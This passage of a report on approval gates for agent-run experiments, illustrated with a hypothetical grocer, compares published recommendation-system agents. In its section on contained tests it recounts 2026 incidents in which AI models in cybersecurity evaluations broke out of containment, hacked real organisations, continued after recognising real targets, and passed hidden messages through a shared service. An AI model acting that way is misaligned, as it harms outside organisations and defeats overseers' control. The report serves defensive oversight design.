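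The simulation itself can run automatically if it meets the six conditions. The main risk is to privacy. If the grocer builds its simulated shoppers from real purchase histories and sends them to an outside company's model, it discloses personal data. The grocer can avoid this by inventing the shoppers or running the model on its own machines.

### Shadow running and trials on employees

In shadow running, the new version receives a copy of live requests and computes answers that users never see. This shows how fast the new version is under real conditions, how often it fails and how often its answers differ from the old version's. It can't show how people would react to those answers. A shopper's next click, for example, is a response to the old page, so the next request the new version receives follows from the old version's suggestions rather than its own.

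The hidden computation can still affect customers. If the copied request is an order and the new version processes it in full, the grocer may charge the card twice, send a second confirmation or reserve stock that nobody will collect. The new version therefore needs dummy payment, email and stock systems. The gate can send a marked order through it and confirm that only the dummies respond.

Copying every request can roughly double the computing required, and if both versions use the same database, the extra load may slow the live site. The grocer can start by copying 1% of requests and have software stop the copying when live pages slow down. The copied requests also contain current addresses and purchases, so they need the same clearance as stored logs.

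A trial on employees is often the last step before the public sees a change, and many companies treat it as internal. It fails the first condition because employees are real people. They may spend their own money at the price being tested, and a colleague reading the results might recognise who bought a pregnancy test. They may also find it hard to refuse to take part, which is why European privacy regulators count them as vulnerable.

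The trial is also a weak test. Detecting even a halving of purchases on the new checkout page takes over 1,200 people, and many companies employ fewer than that. Employees know the product too well to be confused where a customer might be. A staff trial can catch an obvious fault, but the gate should handle it as a small live experiment.

### Contained tests that reached real organisations

The containment failures of 2026 happened in cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well an AI model can break into computers. In a typical exercise, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's machine. Developers often switch off safeguards used in customers' versions to find out what the model can do. This is safe only if the model can't reach real machines.

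Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assumed that its cybersecurity tests couldn't reach the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor Irregular had left access open without either company knowing. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs and found six in which a model had entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company.

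Six runs out of 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but nobody noticed the failures for a long time. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and the two affected organisations it could reach at first had detected nothing. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, and said it saw no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

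The developers also could not rely on the models to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Only an internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, and by then it had already broken in. Anthropic rightly warns against concluding much from a comparison of three incidents.

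Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. In a later assessment, it conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity". It has since added a test that places a model in a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs. The identity-verification company Sumsub (2026) reports that such tests must now use verified offline environments with defined boundaries and real-time monitoring. Dey reports for Reuters that new software looks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. The software blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

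Some tests give a model internet access on purpose, so checking that the environment is offline doesn't help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions. A person should decide whether to start a test like this, because it isn't isolated even if everyone involved is careful.

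Irregular also tested models for other developers. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. An unnamed source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model also changed the hacked company's internal systems. If so, the victim had to find and reverse those changes as well as close the security gap.

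Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. Google confirmed this only in September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. It had known since late July but saw no need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google maintains that the model stopped in all three instances and caused no harm. Google made sure the companies knew, and the testing firm, Irregular, changed its testing processes, according to Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*.

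Irregular, an outside testing specialist, traced its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, according to SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Several developers had therefore relied on the same faulty environment, and hiring Irregular had not given any of them an independent check. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the repairs are adequate. One critic told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that Irregular's account lacked dates and any criteria others could use to verify the improvements.

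OpenAI's main case was different because nobody had left a connection open by mistake. OpenAI's first statement (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated, and the company had tested it. But in July, several of its models worked around the controls and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their exercises. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used accounts on four other outside services and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

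OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the incident to conditions that an approval gate could have checked. Even if each test's environment was disposable, an internal service shared by many tests kept files from one run to the next, and agents that were supposed to work alone used it to leave one another messages.

The tests also had no effective limit on effort. The agents mainly responsible used extremely large amounts of computation, often on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages. Capping the computation agents can use in a test is a safety measure as well as a way to limit spending. A cap, together with a permitted way to give up, might have ended many of these runs before the agents turned to other companies'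 systems.

OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it had not applied it to these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One team had also noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of missed warning as a central finding of the company's technical report.

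OpenAI has since separated its test environments more strictly, so that one compromised component shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule rightly requires staff to justify continuing, but 30 minutes is a long time for software that can act in seconds. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

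### What "internal" has to mean

All these models had been asked to break into something, usually with fewer safeguards than normal, so the cases are poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent would attack another company. They are better evidence that people can be wrong about containment for months. An open connection can cause damage even without an attack. If the grocer's test environment can still reach the live email server, a routine test of order confirmations will email real customers.

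An internal test can start without approval only if "internal" describes what the environment allows at the time of the run. The gate should repeat the checks before every test, since a change elsewhere may have opened a route out of the environment since the last one. The checking software should belong to neither the agent nor an outside contractor. It should also record the environment version, settings and results of each run, so that the company can find the affected runs if a fault turns up three months later. This is the main requirement in the SC Media commentary.

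OpenAI's experience shows why passing the checks isn't always enough. They can rule out only the routes that someone thought to try, and a capable agent may find others. How much more the gate should require depends on what runs inside the environment:

- For a fixed program, such as a script that trains a ranking model, the six checks are enough.
- An agent that writes and runs its own code also needs a second barrier, live monitoring and an automatic stop that it can't edit.
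- If the test asks a model to break into systems or switches off its safeguards, a person should approve it even when every check passes.

A second barrier adds much less protection if the same mistake can make both fail. Suppose each barrier fails in one run out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one run out of a million. If both barriers depend on one settings file and an error there causes most of the failures, both fail together in close to one run out of 1,000. The grocer could put one barrier in the test environment and the other in the company's network, with different people in charge of each.

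The learning-rate test needs only the first level of protection. The training script runs without a network connection, reads only logs cleared for improving the ranking, and stops at its spending cap, so the agent can start it without human approval. Before the agent runs the new model in shadow on live requests, the gate has to check the new environment from the beginning.

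## What do deployed agent-run systems leave to people?

When a new model moves from an isolated environment to a test on real users, someone has to decide when the test starts, what would stop it and whether to keep the change. Four published accounts describe how companies divide these decisions between people and agents for recommendation systems, which choose the videos, products or advertisements each person sees.

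Two of the systems belong to Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that propose changes to recommendations, write the code and analyse the live tests. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly adjusts how the app recommends products. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a platform at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, that staff operate through a chat window. In the fourth system, built at YouTube by Wang and colleagues, one agent works offline and another manages live tests. The builders of each system reported their own results, which outsiders can't check against the company's data.

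| System | What the agent may change | Who starts the live test | What stops it | Who decides on launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentX | Ranking code, and settings on a permitted list | A person approves the idea, creates the test and authorises the rollout | Instability in the canary release, or severe damage to a guardrail metric | A launch review, after the agent's verdict |
| YouTube's system | Training method, model structure and reward | The online agent | The online agent, when other candidates look better | Engineers review the results; the account names no final approver |
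| A/B Agent | Recommendation strategies and their settings | The strategy goes live after automatic checks and a human check for system-level risks | Gains level off, the budget runs out or guardrails rule out further attempts | Not stated |
| RecSys Factory | Data preparation, training runs and suggested settings | Staff, through chat | Each team's own testing system | Staff |

### What the agents may change

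AgentX can change only the settings on a whitelist, which engineers use to keep it away from controls such as those that schedule and serve requests. Unlike a list of forbidden settings, a whitelist blocks any setting nobody thought of. But a whitelist that contains only names doesn't limit the size of a change, so each entry also needs a permitted range. If the grocer's list included the delivery fee without a range, an agent could raise it from $3 to $3.10 or to $30.

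The coding agent must leave every new feature switched off and start any new setting at the control group's existing value. Adding the code then changes nothing for users, so the company can review the code and the live test separately.

AgentX also revises its own instructions. One agent studies past failures and another rewrites the instructions of a single component, such as the agent that generates ideas. The system accepts the new version if it scores better on a replay of past tasks and passes a check that it preserves the limits on tools and the rules on human review. In one five-round trial, the replay score rose from 75% to 98%. Lao and colleagues don't list a person's approval among the conditions for accepting an edit. Some of AgentX's approval rules are written in an agent's instructions, so a faulty edit could weaken them. A company should keep such rules in software that no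 agent can rewrite.

The YouTube agents have more freedom, since they can redefine the reward itself. To find ideas for a new reward, an agent runs its own queries on users' records and might learn, for example, that people watch shared videos for longer. Wang and colleagues write the whole task as

maximise M(Φ), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

where Φ is the configuration of the system, M stands for the company's main metrics and G for constraints such as the cost of training.

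Tencent's platform gives its agent much less freedom. Staff have written 29 fixed procedures for tasks such as preparing a sample or starting a training run, and the language model mostly chooses a procedure and fills in a few values. A person can inspect a procedure once and know roughly what every later run will do. The drawback is that the agent can't invent a new model structure, which YouTube's agent did.

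One Tencent team adjusts the weights that help determine which offers customers see after a payment. An agent forecasts the effect of a proposed weight, but staff make the change. They made about 920 changes in 30 days, within limits approved in advance.

The same agent found an item whose weight on the live page was 67 times lower than the one staff had entered, because a separate system that limits traffic had changed it. Anyone who approved the entered value had approved a setting that never ran. The grocer's gate should therefore read a setting back from the live site after the test starts and compare it with the approved value.

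Ao and colleagues also describe NOVA, another Tencent system, which runs simpler tasks automatically and works with a person on more complex ones. But complexity is a poor guide to harm. A one-line code change can raise the price of cereal for shoppers, while a complicated change to how a model trains on stored logs may never affect them.

### Who starts the live test

Lao and colleagues call AgentX's work autonomous, but the instructions printed at the end of their paper require a person to act several times before a test reaches its full audience. The steps are:

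1. An agent proposes up to five ideas, and a second agent checks whether each is feasible, fits the objective and repeats earlier work. It may pass at most two per round as ready.
2. A person approves, revises, defers or rejects each idea that passed.
3. The coding agent writes and tests the change.
4. The launch agent pauses and asks a person for the name and location of the A/B test. It "must not auto-create AB experiments", so the person has to create the test.
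5. The agent looks for a group of users that no other experiment is using, then enters the settings.
6. After a minimum waiting period, the agent may start the staged rollout, but only if a person explicitly authorises it.

The person creates the test at step 4, before the agent enters the settings at step 5. Creating the test is therefore weak approval, since the person may be looking at an empty form. The authorisation at step 6 can be much stronger, provided the person sees the final settings and the agent can't change them afterwards, as at LinkedIn.

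These rules are also only instructions to a language model, and Lao and colleagues don't say whether Kuaishou's testing platform would block a test that the agent created against the rules. The grocer could enforce the rule by giving the agent an account without permission to create tests or start a rollout.

At YouTube, the online agent makes the decisions that AgentX leaves to people. Once a day it ranks every candidate the offline agent has produced, trains the best new ones, assigns live traffic to them and collects the results. Engineers need only supply the original research idea and review the metrics at the end. Wang and colleagues put the engineering time at zero hours for the agents' experiments, compared with one to ten hours for manual ones. Some of the time saved would have gone on repetitive work, but during some of it an engineer might have noticed a problem before any viewer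 did.

In one case the agent had no offline measure to guide it, so it tuned four settings of the reward through live tests alone. In two weeks it found a combination that raised the site-wide metric by 0.05%, after engineers had failed for months to find one that worked. That is a real advantage, but the agent had to test every combination on live viewers. Approval at launch would have covered the final combination but none of the earlier ones.

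Kuaishou's A/B Agent first puts each strategy through automatic checks and a panel of five AI judges, whose scores can help filter out weak ideas before anyone sees them. Jiang and colleagues had a separate model score strategies on the same criteria and compared the scores with live results. Strategies that improved the main metric averaged 7.33 for correctness, while those that worsened it averaged 3.33. Human experts also review the strategies and may block system-level risks, but they may not alter a strategy or judge its benefits.

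Judging benefits from the data makes sense, but the description doesn't define a system-level risk. A strategy that pushes people towards expensive products could increase sales without harming the servers, and then there might be no one responsible for assessing its effect on shoppers.

At Tencent, staff start experiments themselves by typing a request in chat. Ao and colleagues mention four safeguards: checks on the format of requests, unit tests in an isolated environment, a threshold for A/B results and code review by engineers. They explicitly describe these as team conventions, not hard gates. A team in a hurry can skip a convention, so conventions protect users less than controls that the software enforces.

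Tencent's platform has a formal approval step, which applies when a training run fails. An agent reads the error logs and sends the responsible person a card with a diagnosis and new settings. The person can approve the settings, reject them or supply different ones, and the platform records the choice. If the agent's stated confidence is below 0.4, the card disables the approve option, so the person has to work out the settings. This is useful in any approval gate, although it can miss mistakes that a model makes with high stated confidence.

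Tencent tried this process for eight days with two test accounts and 16 runs. Nine runs finished normally, three ended in the training stage, and three stopped earlier because of problems with the data. The last was still waiting for someone to answer its card when the trial ended. At most a few of these runs could have produced a card, and none of the cards were about starting a live experiment. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to estimate how often people approve or how quickly they respond.

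The reasons for involving people are more informative than the trial. Some of the agent's diagnoses made sense technically but broke business limits that it couldn't see. Operators also took into account upcoming campaigns and regulatory freezes, which nobody had recorded anywhere the agent could read. A gate that relies on written rules would also miss anything unrecorded. If the grocer has promised a regulator not to change prices this month, someone has to enter that promise into the gate, or a person who knows about it has to review each price proposal.

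### What happened to AgentX's 374 ideas

Lao and colleagues report on three copies of AgentX that worked for three weeks on Kuaishou's main video feed and its recommendations for local services. The agents produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review. Six of those failed during coding or launch preparation. The other 100 went live, and ten did well enough to qualify for full release.

Most of the 268 rejections had little to do with risk. The counts in this table come from the published percentages and are approximate.

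| Reason for rejection | Share | Ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Another experiment was already using the setting | 64.7% | 173 |
| The system lacked the necessary data about users or items | 14.5% | 39 |
| The idea broke a hard constraint, the whitelist or a limit on what the agent can do | 7.5% | 20 |
| A switch that the idea depended on was off | 6.4% | 17 |
| The idea repeated a past or current experiment | 5.2% | 14 |
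| The hypothesis was weak, a guardrail was at risk or the test would probably find nothing | 1.2% | 3 |
| The current system couldn't support the idea | 0.6% | 2 |

The 1.2% figure probably understates how many ideas were weak or risky. Lao and colleagues gave each idea only one reason, using a fixed order of priority that put conflicts over settings first and missing data last. An idea that conflicted with another test and also threatened a guardrail would count only as a conflict. Of the 42 ideas left after the higher-priority reasons were applied, three, or 7%, were weak or risky. If the same proportion held for all 268 ideas, about 19 would be weak or risky. That number would include both dangerous ideas and merely unpromising ones.

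The conflicts also limited the number of live tests, though not by design. Of the 201 ideas without conflicts, 106 (53%) passed. Lao and colleagues suggest checking for conflicts before the agents generate ideas. If that check had replaced the 173 conflicting ideas with ones that passed at the same rate, another 91 would have passed, almost doubling the number of tests for people to start and supervise. A company should decide how many live tests it can oversee before it removes such a bottleneck.

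The figures don't separate the ideas that people rejected from those that the checking agent rejected, so readers can't tell how much the human review contributed. Over the three weeks, the share of ideas that passed rose from 15% to 45%, while the number of experiments running at once grew from 15 to 60. Lao and colleagues credit improvements in the system, but more lenient reviewers could have produced the same rise, and the published figures don't rule this out.

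Ninety changes reached users without qualifying for full release. Most may have had no noticeable effect, but Lao and colleagues don't report how many people saw them or how many of the changes worsened a guardrail metric. Both numbers are needed to judge how well the early gate protected users.

In a separate study, AgentX worked on the structure of recommendation models and could reject many more ideas offline. It set up 214 experiments combining published techniques and completed 180 of them on stored data. Of these, 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own model, and 22 went on to live tests. About one candidate in ten therefore reached users, compared with more than one in four in the three-week deployment. The two studies tested different kinds of change, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the case for testing as much as possible on stored data first.

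### What stops a test

AgentX starts with a canary release, watches the change for a minimum period before expanding it, and halts the rollout if monitoring detects instability. After that, severe deterioration in guardrail metrics blocks the change, and moderate deterioration sends it to a person. A third group of metrics are only observed. A change that does moderate damage can still go ahead after a special review if its benefits are large enough.

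Kuaishou chose this approach because a bad result on a single metric is often due to chance. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent metrics, and each gives a false alarm in 5% of harmless tests. If one alarm were enough to reject a change, the company would reject 64% of its harmless changes (1 − 0.95^20).

To avoid this, AgentX combines several business objectives into one score based on estimated lifetime value. This reduces false alarms, but a gain for the company can cancel out a loss for users. Suppose the grocer adds three points for each 1% increase in revenue and deducts one for each 1% increase in complaints. A change that raises revenue by 2% and complaints by 4% scores +2 and looks like an improvement. A reviewer should therefore see the separate metrics as well as the total.

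The agent that monitors AgentX's running tests may only observe and report. Because it can't change settings, it can't disrupt a test by misreading the data, but it also can't end a harmful test at night. It uses current data only to check that the test is working and judges effects using complete days of data, so it wouldn't assess harm that began this morning until tomorrow at the earliest. The grocer could avoid most of this delay by giving separate software permission only to return everyone to the old version when a severe limit is crossed.

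A/B Agent has a mathematical rule for weighing gains against losses. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a tested strategy is

U = Σ w_j ρ_j Δ_j − λ Σ w_k max(0, −ρ_k Δ_k)

The first sum covers the main metrics and the second covers the guardrail metrics. Δ is the measured change in a metric, w is the metric's importance, and λ sets the penalty for worsening a guardrail metric. The last factor, ρ, lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the system's confidence in the measurement.

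Suppose sales rise by 2.6% with full confidence, while a guardrail metric falls by 1.1% with a confidence of 0.3. With both weights at 1 and λ at 2, the penalty is 2 × 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.66, so U is 1.94. If the system were certain of the fall, the penalty would be 2.2 and U would be 0.4. Being less certain about the harm therefore gives the strategy a higher score. This is reasonable when choosing what to try next, since it keeps the system from reacting to noise. But it is backwards as a safety rule, because weak evidence of a possible harm is a reason to limit exposure until there is better evidence.

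Jiang and colleagues report five live rounds, each of which used 10% of traffic, with a control group of the same size, and took one or two days. In the second round, all four guardrail metrics fell, though none of the falls was statistically significant. The largest was a 1.1% fall in the value of goods sold through live streams (95% interval from −2.5% to +0.2%). The system then went on to a third strategy.

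That decision was defensible, since chance could explain all four results. But a loss of 2.5% was also consistent with the data, and rounds this short miss the weekly pattern that LinkedIn's one-week minimum is meant to capture. For a live test, the grocer could require the lower end of the interval to be above the guardrail's limit before expanding exposure. That would take more data but would prevent a small, noisy test from counting as evidence of safety.

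YouTube's online agent stops a test when its candidate falls out of the top group in the daily ranking. This saves traffic for better ideas, but the rule only compares candidates with each other. A harmful candidate keeps running if the agent still predicts it will outperform the alternatives, unless the agent also considers the guardrail in its instructions.

### Who makes the launch decision

AgentX ends its analysis with a verdict of keep, extend or discard. To get a "keep", a change must improve its main metric by a minimum amount, the result must be statistically significant, and the guardrails must show no unacceptable damage elsewhere. The printed instructions are stricter for experiments on both of Kuaishou's platforms, where a guardrail violation on either one blocks a "keep".

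One experiment shows how the verdict can send an idea back. AgentX proposed giving a higher rank to videos that people share, save or replay, and tested the formula

score = base score × (1 + βP)

where P measures this activity and β sets its influence. User watch time rose by 0.021%, which the agent judged unreliable, while the number of active devices fell by 0.023%. The agent concluded that the formula also promoted low-quality videos that bait people into sharing them. Its second version counted only activity above a threshold, varied the weight with how active each user was and started from a score more closely tied to viewing time. User watch time then rose by 0.071% and the user-experience guardrails stayed stable.

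The agent handled the failure well, but it didn't need a live test to discover that people share bait videos. A video moderator could have predicted this from the first formula, before any user saw the worse recommendations.

A launch review can still stop changes that test well. In the separate study of model structures, five of the 22 live tests had positive results, but only two qualified for release. Lao and colleagues say a change needed both a positive result and approval in the launch review. They don't say why the other three failed to qualify, so it's unclear whether reviewers found harm, excessive cost or weak evidence.

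Whoever makes the decision also needs figures that the proposing agent can't invent. In its offline research, AgentX uses ordinary software to extract results from training logs and uses the language model only to interpret them. It also records in advance how a change is supposed to work. In one run, accuracy rose slightly, but AgentX didn't count the gain as a success because the logs showed that the new component had been almost inactive throughout training. After a one-line correction, the component worked and the improvement was about seven times as large. A check like this would help the person reviewing a launch, since a metric can improve for reasons unrelated to the change being tested.

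Jiang and colleagues don't say who decides whether to launch A/B Agent's strategies. Whoever decides should be cautious about the headline result, a 4.8% increase in the value of goods sold, because it comes from the fifth strategy, the best-selling of the five, and choosing the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the benefit. All four guardrail metrics rose, but each interval included zero, so the data don't establish that any of them improved. A longer confirmation test of the fifth strategy alone would give a fairer estimate.

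At YouTube, people take the final step by reviewing the metrics that the online agent has collected. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the reviewers have formal power to refuse a launch. The division is clearer in AutoLR, which leaves full release to people. A company copying any of these systems should name the person who can refuse a launch, because reviewing the metrics doesn't by itself give anyone that power.

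### Do the gates consider consent, privacy or users' interests?

None of the four accounts lists consent or privacy among its conditions for starting a live test. The conditions are mostly business results, technical feasibility and conflicts with other experiments. AgentX's formula for ranking ideas is the most explicit:

S = λ_o O + λ_b B + λ_f F + λ_h H + λ_e E − λ_r R

O is the fit with the objective, B is whether the idea makes sense for the business, F is feasibility, H is whether the coding agent has all the details it needs, and E is the strength of the evidence. R is risk, which covers repeated ideas, missing data, an overly broad scope and "unsafe trade-offs". Each λ is a weight. Harm to users could count as an unsafe trade-off, but high enough scores on the other terms would outweigh it. Consent and legal limits on data need a separate check that can reject an idea whatever its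 score.

AgentX's reviewing agent also checks "user constraints", but the user is the engineer who asked for ideas. The people watching the videos have no say at this stage.

The lack of a privacy condition matters for some of the experiments. In Kuaishou's local-services business, a separate agent studies each person's profile and past behaviour and suggests changes to the advertising. In the published example, it inferred that someone who worked as a driver and had searched for vehicle prices would be interested in car advertisements. AgentX assessed whether the suggestion was feasible, wrote the code and took it to a live test. Lao and colleagues report a 4.7% increase in revenue. In the EU, scoring people this way on a large scale would usually require a privacy assessment, which the published steps for this test don't include.

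Lao and colleagues classify the 39 ideas that failed for lack of data as an infrastructure problem, to be solved by making more information available. Sometimes that will be right, but if a company has deliberately kept occupations or health purchases out of its recommendation system, the missing data is a safeguard. The grocer's gate should distinguish data that engineers haven't connected yet from data that the agent isn't allowed to use.

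The systems measure some things that matter to users. YouTube's possible signals include survey responses as well as watch time, and AgentX uses guardrails for user experience, although Lao and colleagues don't fully explain what these contain. People can say in a survey that they regret what they watched, which watch time can't show. But AgentX's main reported result is a 0.561% increase in the time people spend in the app, which could mean that they found better videos or had a harder time stopping.

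The same ambiguity affects A/B Agent's result. In the fifth round, the value of goods sold rose by 4.8% but the number of orders by only 1.1%, so the average order value increased by about 3.7%. The wide intervals make the exact figure unreliable. Shoppers may have found better products, or the app may have steered them towards more expensive ones. The reported metrics can't distinguish between these explanations, but returns, complaints and a short survey some weeks later would help.

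These omissions don't prove that the companies ignore privacy or users' interests. Privacy staff may control access to the records before any agent sees them, and there is little reason to describe their work in a technical paper. Wang and colleagues expect engineers to spend more time defining "ethical constraints" as agents take over the modelling, so they seem to see this as a job for people. Until someone writes those constraints into the gate, a test proposed by an agent may break them and still pass every automatic check.

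If the grocer adopted AgentX's checks and put prices on the whitelist, the checking agent would have good reason to mark the cereal price proposal as ready. The price setting is available, no earlier test has tried $5.49, the code is simple, and the higher price will probably raise revenue. The person at the approval step would then be the only one who might ask about refunds, or about shoppers who didn't know they were in a test.

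## How can the criteria be combined into one approval rule?

The cereal price would get through AgentX's checks because good scores for feasibility and revenue can outweigh a bad one for risk. A gate can prevent this by taking the criteria in a fixed order, instead of adding them up, and stopping at the first one that settles the case:

1. If the law or the company's own policy forbids the experiment, refuse it.
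2. If a law requires a review first, or may require one, hold the experiment for the person responsible for that review.
3. If the experiment has passed the checks for an isolated test, run it.
4. If it falls within an approved range and the harm budget can cover it, run it within limits.
5. Send everything else to a person, including any experiment that the gate can't classify.

Published frameworks contain parts of this rule, but the combination is not an established standard. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) matches controls to what an agent may do: if the agent only gives advice, a person decides; if it carries out low-risk actions itself, software estimates their impact beforehand; and high-risk, irreversible actions are checked before and after. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests automating low-risk, reversible actions and keeping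 human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. Both papers rely on argument and examples, so they support sorting actions by risk but can't show how many harmful tests this rule would stop.

### Why this order

Suppose the grocer's agent wants to train a model on shoppers' private messages. It could do this in a perfectly isolated environment, so a gate that checked isolation first would start the run. Legal review similarly comes before approved ranges, because a product manager can accept a risk to sales but can't waive a privacy assessment. If an existing assessment covers the experiment, the gate moves on to the next step. A proposal that clears legal review still has to pass the remaining steps.

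The approval rule should check whether a test is isolated before it checks approved ranges, because isolated tests can't reach users. These tests shouldn't count against the harm budget, and nobody should have to write an approved range for every learning rate.

Sending unclassified experiments to a person protects against changes nobody foresaw, which matters most when an agent invents new ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes the same default for software that reads bank statements and invoices, sending any document of an unfamiliar type or with an unrecognised currency to review. The drawback is a long review queue at the start, when the company has approved few ranges.

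Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, also keeps some checks out of the scoring. The framework covers agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. An update has to pass every mandatory check, such as a limit on data access, and better performance can't make up for a failure. Lonkar also assigns each update to a risk tier before anyone evaluates it, so that a team can't see a promising result and then decide the change was low-risk.

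The right level of approval can depend on where an action takes place as well as what it does. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sets permissions for agents that manage Kubernetes, software for running programs across many servers. An agent may change a program on its own in a development environment, but it must notify someone if the change is in staging (a test copy of the live system) and get approval if it is in production (the live system itself). It needs approval to delete anything even in development, and it can't delete anything in production. Narasimha reports no measured results, and Lonkar tested only the statistical part of the framework, on simulated data.

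### Approved ranges

A chemistry laboratory has tried covering a whole series of experiments with a single approval. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent decide which samples a real instrument should measure from a plate of 28 small reactions comparing ways of making a dye. A researcher approved the objective, the metric, the measuring method, the volume and number of injections into the instrument, and the permitted samples. Once switched on by the researcher, the agent could choose measurements without asking again. In one period of almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

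The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Most of these involved ordinary problems, such as a full queue or a repeated request. Only one was an attempt to use the instrument before the researcher had enabled the agent. The trial is therefore better evidence that people can approve a series once and leave an agent to work than that the limits would stop an agent that repeatedly tried to exceed them.

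However, about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the database, outside the approval step. It did no harm because the campaign used exactly 20 injections. An engineer at the grocer could raise a cap from 5% of shoppers to 50% in the same way. The gate should offer a quick way to amend a range, require the same approval as for the original, and block any other edit to it.

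A generous limit may also change how an agent works. In replays of the stored measurements, the agent usually found the best reaction at about its seventh injection. When it had enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the samples in order and didn't reach the best one until the 21st. Liu and colleagues ran that version only once, but an agent allowed to test on half of all shoppers could similarly use more of them than it needs.

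For the grocer, an approved range for one ranking weight might contain these terms:

- The weight stays between 0.8 and 1.2, measured from today's value of 1.0.
- Each test reaches at most 5% of shoppers and lasts at most a week.
- The test uses only data that the current privacy assessment covers.
- Separate software ends the test if orders fall by more than 1%.
- The range expires after three months, and a named person owns it.

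### The harm budget

Each test must stay within an approved range, and all tests share one harm budget. Before a test starts, the gate calculates the residual harm if the change turns out to be faulty and nobody notices until the test's planned end. It then reserves that amount from the budget.

A test of the ranking weight on 5% of the grocer's 40,000 daily visitors exposes 14,000 people in a week. If a fault costs each of them $0.20 and a tenth of the harm is unrecoverable, the gate sets aside $280. A monthly budget of $5,000 covers 17 such tests, and the 18th needs human approval. If a test ends after three days, the gate returns $160 for the four unused days.

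The gate sets aside the full $280 for each test, even if only one in fifty is likely to be faulty, because faults can have a common cause. If the agent copies the same mistake into all 17 tests, the residual harm is $4,760, which is still within the budget.

Harm can also grow faster than the number of unreviewed tests, since an agent may build a new test on the faulty result of an old one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the average cost per action as

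T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is to review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when it is smaller. If β is 1.5 and h is 30% of c, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. If h rises to 80% of c, that share falls to 8%. These values are only illustrative, but they give the grocer a reason to have someone review a sample of the tests within an approved range, even if each one looks too safe to be worth the time.

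### When does a full review pay for itself?

Every experiment that reaches the last step needs a person's attention, but not necessarily an hour of it. Let p be the probability that the experiment is harmful, H the residual harm if it is, k the chance that a review catches the problem, and c the cost of the review and the delay. Without a review, the expected loss is pH. With one, it is c + p(1 − k)H, because some harmful experiments still get through. The review is therefore worth having when

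p × k × H > c

For the checkout page that confused shoppers, suppose p is 2%, k is 50% and c is $200. If the grocer can't repair any of the harm, H is $24,320 and the left side is about $243, so the page needs a full review. If repairs remove 90% of the harm, H is $2,432 and the left side is about $24, so it doesn't need one. With these values, the dividing line is a residual harm of $20,000.

A short look can still be worthwhile below that line. If it costs $10 and catches a quarter of harmful tests, it saves about $12 on average when H is $2,432. The reviewer can also turn the proposal into an approved range, so similar proposals don't need review again. A company should use its own measured catch rate for k, since 50% is only an assumption here.

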